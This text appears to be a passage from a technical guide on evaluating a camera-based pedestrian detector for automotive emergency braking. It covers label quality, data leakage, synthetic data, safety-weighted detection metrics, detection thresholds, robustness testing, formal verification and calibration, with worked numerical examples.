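| KITTI, clear objects at least 40 pixels tall | 2.4% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
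| Cityscapes, all objects | 8.4% | 3.8% | 0.1% |
| Cityscapes, clear objects at least 40 pixels tall | 3.6% | 2.1% | 0.1% |

The KITTI counts include the "don't care" regions, so much of the 57.4% reflects a labelling convention rather than carelessness. However, a team building a braking system should not simply adopt the stricter count, because it would leave out children whom a car at 50 km/h still has time to avoid. With KITTI's camera, an adult appears about 40 pixels tall at 30 metres, but a 1.1-metre child appears that tall only at 20 metres.

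The new labels also changed the detectors' scores. On KITTI, a model trained on the original labels fell from 78.5 to 27.3 in average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed and false detections. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose detector, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. The trained model had probably learned not to detect the objects that KITTI's annotators had left unlabelled.

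Software can find some label errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output. In Penquitt and colleagues' 2025 experiment, such tools missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because they can only propose a correction where the detector detects something. Cheap manual correction can make a dataset worse. When annotators answered only the question "Is the object a pedestrian?", they introduced several hundred new errors. Results improved when 11 people judged whether the object was a real human and 11 judged what the person was doing. The share of "yes" answers gives a soft label, such as 0.73 for eight out of 11, which preserves real ambiguity. For the pedestrian detector, the team should have people check a random sample of complete images without seeing the detector's output.

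Careful annotators can still produce wrong labels if the sensor data are misleading. A rotating lidar typically takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, and a car on a motorway can move 3 metres in that time. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (Justo Miro, af Klinteberg and colleagues, 2026) found boxes up to 2.5 metres out of place in the datasets it examined. Correcting them changed benchmark scores by more than a new method typically improves on the previous best. A pedestrian walks only about 15 centimetres during a scan, so this error matters more for labels on fast vehicles.

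### Leakage between training and test data

Leakage means that information about the test data has influenced the model during training. Randomly assigning individual video frames to the training and test sets easily causes it. If 80% of the frames go into the training set, about 96% of the test frames will have a neighbour there, recorded 50 milliseconds earlier or later, so the model will have trained on nearly the same picture of almost every test pedestrian.

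Keeping whole recordings together prevents this, but test cars often drive the same streets again. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) reports that every method tested for mapping the road from sensor data did significantly worse when the training and test data came from separate places. In *Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026), driving models correctly predicted parts of junctions that no camera could see. Two of the models used only the current frame, so they must have learned the layout from training drives through the same place. Versions trained without that location left the drivable area on a left turn that the original models had completed safely.

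A pedestrian detector depends less on the road layout, so repeated routes may distort its scores less. But the posters and signposts that could cause false detections stay in place, so a model can learn to ignore those particular ones. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (2026) lists remedies that include splitting the data by route and separating training and test data in both space and time.

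A team can look for leakage by computing a perceptual hash of each image, a short code that changes little when the image changes little, and counting the test images whose hash nearly matches that of a training image. This finds near-copies, but finding images of the same street at different times of day requires recorded positions. *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software* (2024) describes another check, in which a team deliberately leaks some test data into the training set and retrains the model. Leaking 10–20% of the data raised scores sharply on a clean split, but by no more than 5% on a split that already leaked. A small rise therefore suggests existing leakage, although it can also occur because the model already scores close to the maximum.

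Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images in each class for internal testing. This test is valid only if all pictures of the same physical sign are kept in the same set. People who had no part in development create a separate dataset for the final verification.

### Synthetic data

Some driving situations are too rare or too dangerous to record. Simulators such as CARLA can generate them with exact labels and let engineers vary one condition at a time. Abbaspour and colleagues mention Adver-City, a dataset that uses CARLA to recreate dangerous road layouts from accident reports and includes intense glare and heavy fog. Teams can also add weather to real images or create new ones with generative models.

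Hawkins found too few images with heavy rain and filled the gap with synthetic ones, using generative AI for rain and glare, and simple mathematical models for fog. People checked a random sample of the generated images. They could spot absurd images this way, but they couldn't tell whether the detector reacts to generated rain as it does to real rain.

A team can measure the gap between real and synthetic images by comparing how a network responds to each. For a single internal feature, the Fréchet distance is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. If the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 on the real images, and a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5 on the synthetic ones, the distance is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25. The distance has no natural pass mark, so the team should compare it with the distance between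 two sets of real images.

Matched encounters give more direct evidence. Suppose the team stages 300 encounters on a rainy night and generates a synthetic copy of each. If the detector misses 12 of the real pedestrians but only three of the synthetic ones, the synthetic encounters are too easy. Even if it missed 12 in each set, the synthetic encounters would be useless for predicting which real situations are dangerous if it never missed the same pedestrian in both. Training data is simpler to check, because the team can train one model with the synthetic images and one without, then compare both on real images.

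The newest generators are world models, which produce whole scenes that develop over time. Abbaspour and colleagues name Sora 2 and NVIDIA's Cosmos as examples. They propose using such models or simulators to create scenes with hazardous shadows, then adding these to the test set as objective evidence that the system meets its safety requirements. That claim is too strong because they do not report comparing the generated shadows with real ones.

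Sahu and Carlan are more cautious and leave open whether synthetic images can replace collected test data. When they altered images to produce patterns of neuron activity that the original test set lacked, the recogniser missed 98.33% of the stop signs. A miss rate that high may mean that the altered images no longer resembled anything a camera would record.

When the model fails on a synthetic image, the team has good reason to stage the same encounter with a dummy. The team should count successes on synthetic images towards the 299 encounters only if matched tests have shown that synthetic and real results agree. It should also avoid using the same generator for training and test images, because the model can learn to recognise pedestrians by the generator's artefacts.

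### Records an assessor should find

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 has four work products for data: the dataset lifecycle, the evidence from its phases, the safety analyses and the requirements specification. Automotive SPICE, a scheme for assessing suppliers' development processes, also covers data management. For the pedestrian detector, the records should include:

- a dataset specification with the ODD conditions, the number of encounters in each, the maximum label error rate and links to the AI safety requirements
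- labelling instructions that define who counts as a pedestrian, how to treat seated people, wheelchair users and reflections, and how to draw a box around someone who is partly hidden
- provenance for every recording, including the place, date and camera, who labelled it, and which tool generated any synthetic images
- version identifiers that link each trained model to the exact training and test data, with a list of changes between versions
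- known gaps, such as pairs of conditions without any encounters or images from only one country, and what the team has done about each

An evaluation can easily omit known gaps in the data. In Hawkins's example, developers used German images for a vehicle that will drive in the UK. They removed signs that do not exist on British roads, but the remaining images show traffic driving on the right, with most signs on the opposite side from where a British driver would see them. A team in this position should record the difference and test the detector on British roads, including with images collected later from the fleet.

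## Measuring the perception errors that matter for safety

Once the test labels are sound, the team can count the pedestrian detector's errors by comparing its boxes with the labelled ones. The standard scores weight every error equally, whether the missed pedestrian is stepping off the kerb 10 metres ahead or standing 60 metres away. They also count errors frame by frame, whereas the 1% limit on misses applies to whole encounters.

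### The standard detection metrics

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images with 500 labelled pedestrians, and the detector draws 480 boxes at a confidence threshold of 0.5.

| | Pedestrian present | No pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Detector draws a box | 450 correct detections | 30 false detections |
| Detector draws no box | 50 misses | cannot be counted |

Three metrics follow directly from this confusion table:

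- Precision is the share of boxes that are correct: 450/480, or 94%.
- Recall is the share of pedestrians found: 450/500, or 90%. The other 10% is the miss rate.
- False positives per image is the number of false detections divided by the number of images: 30/1,000, or 0.03.

The fourth cell stays empty because nobody can count all the places in an image where there is no pedestrian.

The counts depend on the minimum intersection over union (IoU) required for a correct detection. IoU is the area shared by the predicted and labelled boxes divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes for a pedestrian are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and one lies 10 pixels to the side of the other, they share 3,000 of 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a safety metric for perception, gives the usual minimum as 0.5 or 0.7. The predicted box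 is a correct detection if the minimum is 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false detection and the pedestrian as missed, though the car would probably brake either way.

Average precision combines the results for all confidence thresholds. The team sorts the boxes by confidence, lowers the threshold step by step, and plots precision P against recall R. Average precision is the area under the curve:

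AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Suppose the 400 most confident boxes are all correct, and the remaining 80 include 50 correct and 30 false boxes, evenly mixed when ranked by confidence. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.8, then falls to 0.94 at a recall of 0.9, when all 480 boxes are counted. The area under the precision-recall curve, called average precision, is 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.97, or about 0.90. Mean average precision (mAP) averages this score over object classes, such as cars and pedestrians. Both scores include confidence thresholds that the car will never use.

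### Equal average precision, unequal danger

Detectors A and B each find 450 of the 500 pedestrians and draw 30 false boxes. Their correct and false boxes also come in the same order of confidence, so both have an average precision of 0.90. They miss different people:

| Distance | Pedestrians | Missed by A | Missed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 m | 100 | 40 | 2 |
| 20 to 40 m | 200 | 8 | 8 |
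| Over 40 m | 200 | 2 | 40 |

At 60 km/h, the top speed in the ODD, the car needs about 17 metres to stop. If the detector misses a pedestrian at 20 metres, the car has almost no room to spare, but a pedestrian missed at 40 metres will appear in about 27 more frames before the car has to brake. B is therefore the better detector for this car. On a motorway at 130 km/h, where the stopping distance is about 81 metres, B's weakness would be dangerous too.

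The simplest remedy is to report results by distance band and set a maximum miss rate for each. Teams should also report results separately by light, weather, occlusion, and the pedestrian's age and skin tone. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?*, a 2016 analysis of a leading detector's mistakes, found that small and partly hidden pedestrians were hard to detect. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) uses pixel-level labels to separate pedestrians hidden by other people from those hidden by objects. Teams should report the number of encounters in each group, because 100 labels could all come from five people.

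### Weighting errors by urgency

A distance band does not account for the car's speed. Time to collision (TTC) does, since it is the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. Gamerdinger and colleagues convert it into a weight between 0 and 1:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(3 × (TTC − 2.5)))

With TTC in seconds, the weight is 0.99 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at four seconds. Suppose the car travels at 50 km/h and the pedestrians in the three bands stand in its path at 15, 30 and 50 metres. Their weights are 0.99, 0.73 and 0.04. Dividing the total weight of the missed pedestrians by the total weight of all pedestrians gives a weighted miss rate of 18% for A and 3.7% for B. Without weights, both rates are 10%.

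TTC works less well for pedestrians who are not yet on a collision course. Gamerdinger and colleagues' *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) criticises such measures for treating only colliding objects as critical. It gives full weight to any pedestrian within a circle whose radius is the distance that person walks in four seconds, usually 5 to 6 metres. That is less than the 12 metres a car at 50 km/h needs to stop, and the radius is zero for someone waiting at the kerb. It would be safer to count everyone who could reach the car's path before the car can stop.

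Gamerdinger and colleagues also multiply the weight by the likely severity of injury, which rises with age in their model. For an impact at 50 km/h, their formulas give a severity of 0.50 for an eight-year-old and 0.64 for a 40-year-old. Missing a child therefore lowers a detector's score less than missing an adult, even though detectors miss children more often. A team that uses this weight still needs a separate limit for children.

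Another way to weight an error is by the braking needed to avoid a collision. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, calculate the required deceleration a from the distance R, the closing speed v and the reaction time t. For an object that is standing still or moving at a constant speed:

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

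With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h must brake at 3.7 metres per second squared to stop before reaching a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, and at 6.1 if the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. The score for a miss is the highest deceleration required while the object remains undetected.

For a false detection, the score is the average deceleration multiplied by the duration. In one scene, a false object that would have required gentle braking over 24 frames scored 17.5 metres per second, while one that would have required hard braking over three frames scored 9.5. An assessor of emergency braking should probably rank the second as worse, since sudden hard braking is more likely to cause a rear-end collision. The score does not measure a real loss of speed, because the car in a recording never slows down in response to the false object. The highest score was 200 metres per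 second, or 720 km/h.

Kaul and colleagues applied these scores to three detection systems on two public datasets. Between 65% and 93% of the errors scored below the thresholds for criticality. The errors rated critical still needed checking, because on one dataset about 90% of the missed cars rated critical were outside the path of the car carrying the sensors. The collision check had ignored lanes. They recommend using the scores to find failures for review, not for certification.

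The direction of a position error also matters. A box drawn two metres too far away can delay braking, while one drawn two metres too close makes the car brake early, yet both can have the same IoU. In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give more weight to the near side of an object. If the object's centre is 10 metres away, a part at distance d has a weight of (10/d)², which is 1.56 at 8 metres and 0.69 at 12 metres. Such scores need to be reported with an accuracy score. In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) point out that a detector could meet their safety requirement by placing every box directly in front of the car, which would then never move.

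### Metrics based on the planner

Planner-based metrics compare two plans, one made with the labelled objects and one with the detected objects. An early example is planning KL-divergence (PKL), from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). A neural network, trained on recorded driving, predicts a probability for each position the car might occupy over the next few seconds. PKL adds up the differences between the two predictions over these future moments:

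PKL = Σ D(p_labelled ‖ p_detected)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p_labelled × ln(p_labelled / p_detected) over all positions. A simple example has a single moment and two possible positions, "stopped" and "driven on". With the pedestrian in the scene, the planner gives these positions probabilities of 90% and 10%. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the probabilities are 20% and 80%. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15. If the missed pedestrian is behind the car and does not affect the plan, the divergence is 0.

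*The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) compared PKL with mAP for three detectors. For one of them, mean PKL was 0.77 over all scenes but only 0.13 when the car stood still, while mAP was nearly the same, at 0.53 and 0.49. The drop in PKL is sensible because a missed object matters less to a stationary car. Planner-based metrics can disagree with each other. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) proposed another one and used it to find serious errors that PKL did not reveal.

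*Check Your Blind Spots* (Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a planner to map where missing an object would matter. The method inserts a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and records where it would change the car's action. The paper uses this map to choose which parts of an image to process at high resolution, but a tester could also use it to choose which missed objects to count.

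### Whether the newer metrics predict driving better

A safety-weighted metric is useful only if detectors with better scores cause fewer collisions. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested this with 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight designs and saved each after 36 and 72 hours. Each detector then drove the same 36 routes, about 1.5 km long, with the same planner. Liao and colleagues report a similar comparison for their own metric. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and both groups give absolute values:

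| Metric | Collisions, Schreier and colleagues | Driving score, Schreier and colleagues | Collision rate, Liao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision (mean over classes for Liao and colleagues) | 0.903 | 0.805 | 0.699 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, heading and speed | 0.907 | 0.852 | 0.806 |
| Average precision weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 | below 0.805 | – |
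| Average difference between planned paths | 0.770 | 0.784 | – |
| nuScenes Detection Score combined with a safety score for box position | – | – | 0.925 |

Weighting by distance made average precision better at predicting collisions but worse at predicting the driving score, which also rewards completing the route. The improvement could be chance. Even if all 16 detectors were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.903 would run from about 0.74 to 0.97, and pairs that share a design are not fully independent. Half the detectors had only half the training time, which probably widened the differences in quality and raised all the correlations. Average precision may therefore be a much poorer guide to choosing between two well-trained detectors than these correlations suggest.

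The planner-based metric did worst at predicting collisions, even though it used the same planner that drove the car. One possible reason is that it averages over all frames, so many harmless deviations can hide a few dangerous ones. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) also gives reason for caution about planner metrics. Across published results for eight driving methods, it found a rank correlation of only 0.45 between a collision score from recorded scenes and driving performance in simulation.

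Liao and colleagues don't report how many detectors their correlations are based on, so the uncertainty in those correlations is unclear. Their training experiment is more informative. They trained SparseDrive, a model that both detects objects and plans a path, with the extra weight on the near side of objects. On average over ten training runs, this lowered the collision rate of its planned paths on recorded scenes from 0.111% to 0.078%, but it also lowered the nuScenes Detection Score from 52.4 to 51.5. A team that selected models by detection score alone would therefore have chosen the version with the higher collision rate.

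These experiments reasonably support adding distance or position weights to average precision, but not replacing it with a planner-based score. None tested pedestrian emergency braking.

### The assumption of one planner

Critics object that safety-weighted metrics build in assumptions about how the car will react. TTC usually assumes constant speeds, braking effort assumes the car brakes instead of steering, and PKL depends on one neural network. If the planner changes, different errors may matter.

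Good evidence supports this objection. Pham Cong and colleagues gave a curved-path braking controller image regions chosen for a straight-path one. Its decisions matched those from full high-resolution images less often than when the regions were chosen for the curved path. On one dataset, agreement was 94.6% rather than 97.5%. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) examined cases in which switching to perception that used more compute made a decision worse. For a braking controller, 73–96% of the harm was excessive braking. For a controller that planned a trajectory, nearly all the harm came from collisions and too little clearance.

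Unweighted metrics also make an assumption, because they treat every pedestrian as equally important, which is wrong for any planner. The objection is also weaker for the pedestrian detector than for a general perception system, since the team knows the braking rule and can use it in the metric. A supplier that sells one detector to several carmakers should report raw misses by distance, direction and speed, so that each carmaker can apply its own weights. Each carmaker then has to recalculate its scores whenever it changes its braking rule.

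### From missed frames to missed encounters

The detector misses 10% of pedestrians in single frames. If the errors are independent, the probability of missing a pedestrian in five frames in a row is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If they are fully correlated, so that a pedestrian missed once is missed every time, the probability is 1 in 10. Real errors are partly correlated, because a dark coat or heavy rain affects neighbouring frames alike.

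To measure the correlation, the team collects pairs of consecutive frames that show the same pedestrian. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 pairs begin with a miss, and 800 of those also end with one. After a miss, the chance of another is then 80%, and the correlation between neighbouring frames is (0.8 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1), or 0.78. If each result depends only on the one before it, the probability of five misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8⁴, or 4.1%, which is about 4,000 times what it would be if misses were independent.

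*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) used a two-state Markov chain to hide the vehicle ahead from a simulated self-driving car for periods of varying length. The share of runs without a collision rose with the detection rate only up to about 75%. The length of the gaps in detection mattered much more, and the car could often cope with a low detection rate if every gap was short.

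The Markov chain can still greatly underestimate the probability that the detector misses a pedestrian throughout an encounter. For an encounter of 26 frames, it puts this probability at 0.1 × 0.8²⁵, or 0.04%. But a 10% miss rate per frame could also arise if the detector never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their clothing, and misses the others in about 9% of frames. The 1% alone would exceed the ML component's 0.8% share of the permitted misses. If long gaps in detection occur more often than the chain predicts, the detector may have this problem.

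The safest approach is to count encounters directly. For each one, the team records when the detection first passes the persistence check and whether the car could still stop. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) similarly scores the time between an object entering a safety-critical area and its detection. Where there are too few encounters, *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that uses the rates of single-frame errors to set an upper limit on the probability of a dangerous sequence. The formula can differ between driving conditions because the link between errors in successive frames may be stronger in rain, for example.

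Tracking software also affects how much missed detections matter. A tracker links the detection boxes of one pedestrian across frames and can keep an estimated position through a short gap in detections. In a worked case in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. Counting single misses would greatly overstate the danger of short gaps in that system.

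Tracking can fail even when detection is perfect. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a pedestrian crossing the road. The car detected the pedestrian in every frame but sometimes treated them as a new object. As the probability of losing the track approached 50%, the car could no longer estimate the pedestrian's speed, so it didn't predict the crossing and didn't brake. The team should therefore test the detector and tracker together, and count lost tracks as well as missed detections.

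### Choosing the detection threshold

Even a small increase in the confidence threshold can make a detector miss many more people. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) reports that, on a benchmark for tracking people, dropping the 10% of detections with the lowest confidence raised the share of people never detected in any frame from 18% to 55%.

The persistence check affects this choice. To avoid false alarms, *CarlaNCAP* (2025) requires a pedestrian to be visible to the detector in three consecutive frames. If the pedestrian detector used the same rule and errors were independent between frames, it would take an average of 3.7 frames to confirm a pedestrian at 90% recall and 14 frames at 50%. Those 14 frames last 0.7 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 10 metres. A rule that tolerates gaps reduces this delay. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), for example, treats an error as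 persistent if it appears in 10 of 15 frames.

False detections also persist, because a signpost mistaken for a pedestrian looks much the same from one frame to the next. At one false detection per thousand frames, three in a row would occur about once in 14,000 hours if they were independent. If each had a 50% chance of continuing into the next frame, three in a row would occur nine times an hour, and only the estimate of the supposed pedestrian's path could then prevent unnecessary braking.

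The team should therefore compare thresholds by their effect on encounters and braking, with the tracker and persistence check running. It can count unnecessary braking requests by replaying recorded drives. Suppose validation data give these results:

| Confidence threshold | Missed encounters out of 1,000 | Unnecessary braking requests in 3 million km |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
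| 0.7 | 21 | 0 |

Only a threshold of 0.5 meets both the 0.8% limit on misses and the limit of one unnecessary braking event per million km. The team then fixes this threshold and confirms it on separate test data.

Reporting only one of the two error rates can make a poor setting look good. In *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026), an initial setting triggered braking at least one second before impact in 38 of 41 front collisions, but it also triggered braking in 29 of 46 runs without an incident.

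*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a more cautious system that brakes only after several consecutive urgent scans. In simulation, it missed 75 (0.05%) of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a vehicle ahead, but 24.2% of 34,663 avoidable collisions with crossing road users. Pooling the two groups would give a miss rate of 4.8% and hide the high rate for crossing road users. The system also braked in 1.12% of the crossing trials that needed no braking. This could still be far too often, because a car that met one such harmless crossing every 10 km would brake unnecessarily about 1,100 times per million km.

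## Measuring robustness, uncertainty and the detection of unfamiliar inputs

On the validation data, a confidence threshold of 0.5 met both of the pedestrian detector's limits. In heavy rain or with a dirty lens, real pedestrians may score below that threshold and reflections above it. The team needs to find out how quickly performance falls as images get worse, whether detections that score 0.9 are correct as often in bad weather as in good, and whether the car can detect conditions unlike its training data.

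A risk assessment can help decide where to test most. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) examines five limitations of neural networks in perception: weak generalisation, high computing demands, poor explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air) and lack of robustness. It combines the hazard analysis of ISO 26262 with the threat analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for vehicles. It rates five of its nine threat scenarios as high risk, all of which come from weak generalisation or lack of robustness. Proposed treatments include robust training, uncertainty estimates and detection of unfamiliar inputs.

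These ratings are the authors' judgement and use no incident data, so they can help set priorities but don't measure how often incidents occur. The two analyses can also differ. Late output from the network is rated low risk as an attack because an outsider could hardly cause it, but in the hazard analysis, a late response leaves the driver no time to take over.

### Disturbing the images

To test robustness, the team applies a disturbance of known strength to labelled test images and runs the detector again. The pedestrians are the same, so any change in the result comes from the disturbance.

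| Disturbance | How the team produces it | Measure of strength |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Staged encounters in rain, or artificial rain and fog on recorded images | Rainfall per hour, or visibility in metres |
| Sensor noise | Random changes to each pixel | Standard deviation of the changes |
| Blur | Averaging of neighbouring pixels, along a line to imitate motion | Width of the blur in pixels |
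| Misalignment | Rotation or shift of the image, as if the camera had moved in its mount | Degrees or millimetres |
| Adversarial change | A search for the small change that harms the detector most | Largest change allowed |

*DRIVE-C* (2026) offers a ready-made set of 12 kinds of disturbance for driving images at graded severities, and *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) describes a benchmark with 27 kinds for 3D detection. Some disturbances harm a later step more than the detection itself. If the camera turns sideways by 1°, a pedestrian 30 metres ahead appears about half a metre from their true position. The detector may still draw a good box around the pedestrian, but the car can misjudge whether its path will cross theirs, so the test should continue through to the braking request.

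The usual summary is the relative drop in a performance score P:

drop = (P_clear − P_disturbed) / P_clear × 100%

*How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) reports that detection scores fell by up to 62.90% at night, enough to reduce a score of 50 in clear daylight to about 19. The detectors had trained only on clear daytime scenes, so the figure mainly reflects the effect of leaving a condition out of the training data.

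The relative drop can look harmless when the starting score is high. Suppose, as before, that the pedestrian detector misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 3% at night. Its detection rate falls from 99.8% to 97%, a relative drop of only 2.8%, but the share of pedestrians it misses rises 15-fold. For emergency braking, the team should report the miss rate at each severity and find the point where it crosses the limit. This point is usually easy to find because performance tends to fall steadily as severity increases. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) found this steady decline in all the detectors it tested.

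Adversarial tests look for the worst case instead of a typical one. An attacker could alter image data or place a printed pattern in the scene. One of Pavlitska and colleagues' scenarios is a sticker that makes a network mistake a vehicle for empty road. Test reports should state the largest change allowed and the effort put into the search, because a weak search makes any detector look robust. Even if a thorough search finds no failures, changes it did not try could still cause them.

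### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification computes a guarantee for every input in a defined set, including untested ones. The most successful tools use bound propagation, which starts with the range each input can take and calculates, layer by layer, the range each neuron can reach.

Suppose a tiny network has one input x, between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons, A = max(0, 2x − 1) and B = 1 − x. Its output is A + B. Neuron A lies between 0 and 0.2 and neuron B between 0.4 and 0.6, so the output must lie between 0.4 and 0.8. The true range is only 0.5 to 0.6, because A and B never reach their maximum at the same x. If the safe upper limit for the output is 0.75, this calculation fails to prove that the network is safe, although it is. Splitting the input range at 0.5 gives upper bounds of 0.6 and 0.7 for the two halves, which proves that the network is safe. A large network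 can need a huge number of splits, and if the verification tool runs out of time, the property is neither proved nor disproved.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 tools on 3,373 main-track tasks. The winner solved 94% of them, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. It solved all 186 tasks on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 13,000 parameters, and 160 of 200 tasks on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but some of its tasks allowed only a single pixel to change.

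The task closest to the pedestrian detector used a cut-down version of the object detector YOLO on images of 52 by 52 pixels. A full-HD camera image has about 770 times as many pixels. The permitted disturbances were also very small. One set of tasks covered camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. In another, a classifier was right on 83.54% of its test images, but the winning tool could prove that the answer would stay right on only 66.04% of them when each pixel could change by up to 2/255 of its range. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), which tested two six-layer networks that process dashcam images, the share of cases proved robust fell from 96.82% to zero over five increasing disturbance sizes.

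Verification tools can be wrong too. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which its developers wrote with an AI coding assistant in two months, gave no such answers. Ladner and colleagues also warn that many tools assume exact arithmetic, but hardware rounds numbers, so results very close to a limit can flip.

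Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, made realistic weather easier to verify by letting one number vary instead of thousands of pixels. In the CARLA simulator, they recorded a clear and a foggy image from the same position and blended them:

image(s) = clear + s × (foggy − clear), with s from 0 to 1

They did the same for night and low sun. For four steering networks with between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons, they calculated the largest average steering error that any mixture of strengths along the road could cause. The proof results matched simulated drives in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, the simulated car stayed in its lane but the proof failed, partly because the calculation let the strength change independently at each of 133 points on the road.

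One network's steering error was 69% of the limit in full-strength fog but 101% at a strength of 0.41. With low sun, it was 37% at full strength and 187% at 0.60. The network would have passed in both conditions if the error had been calculated only at full strength. However, the simulated car left its lane at full strength in both conditions, so ordinary driving tests had already exposed the weakness. Ghalan and colleagues have not yet run driving tests at the intermediate strengths, and a blended image may not look like thinner fog.

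For the pedestrian detector, formal verification can therefore only supplement other evidence. It might prove that a slight change in brightness cannot remove a particular detection, but it cannot prove that the detector finds pedestrians in general, because nobody can define the set of all images that contain them.

### Whether confidence matches accuracy

A detector is well calibrated if about 90% of the boxes with a score of 0.9 are correct. To measure this, the team sorts detections into groups by confidence and compares each group's mean confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by group size:

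ECE = Σ (n_group / n_total) × |accuracy − confidence|

Take 1,000 detections in three groups:

| Detections | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.05. The gap between confidence and accuracy is the same size in each group, but the gap in the first group matters most for unnecessary braking. The confidence scores in that group imply 25 false detections, but there are 50.

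A useless detector can also have a low ECE. In this example, 780 of the 1,000 boxes are correct, so a detector that scored every box 0.78 would have an ECE of zero, but its scores could not separate pedestrians from signposts. More seriously, the ECE leaves out the pedestrians a detector misses, because a pedestrian without a box has no score.

Calibration often fails under distribution shift, because ordinary training does not force confidence scores down on images unlike the training data. Suppose reflections on wet roads at night reduce the accuracy of the first group to 0.70 while its confidence stays at 0.95, so the gap grows from 0.05 to 0.25. A common remedy is to fit a correction on validation data, which might lower the confidence from 0.95 to 0.90. The corrected score would match the accuracy on the validation data but would still be 0.20 too high on wet roads at night.

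Averages can hide such failures. If boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct 90% of the time by day and 70% at night, and half the boxes come from each, the overall gap between score and accuracy is zero. The team should calculate the ECE separately for each light and weather condition.

### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a set of networks that developers train separately, usually from different random starting weights, and whose scores the car averages. If five networks score a shape in the fog at 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.5, and the wide spread indicates uncertainty that a single network might not have shown. Ensembles have no guarantee, and like any redundant networks, they can fail on the same inputs and take too long to run.

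Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any model, although a poor model gets a wide margin of error. Suppose the team wants a margin for the detector's distance estimates. It measures the error in 199 encounters that were not used in training and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For 95% coverage, it takes the error in position (199 + 1) × 0.95, which is the 190th. If that error is 1.2 metres, the estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres will contain the true distance in at least 95% of new encounters.

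The guarantee assumes that old and new encounters are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Successive frames of one pedestrian violate this assumption, and so does a change from dry weather to fog. The 95% is also an average over all conditions, so it could be 99% by day and 91% at night. The team can calibrate separately for night if it has enough night encounters. If it knows how the mix of conditions has changed, it can weight the old encounters to match the new mix. Neither method helps with a condition the team has never recorded.

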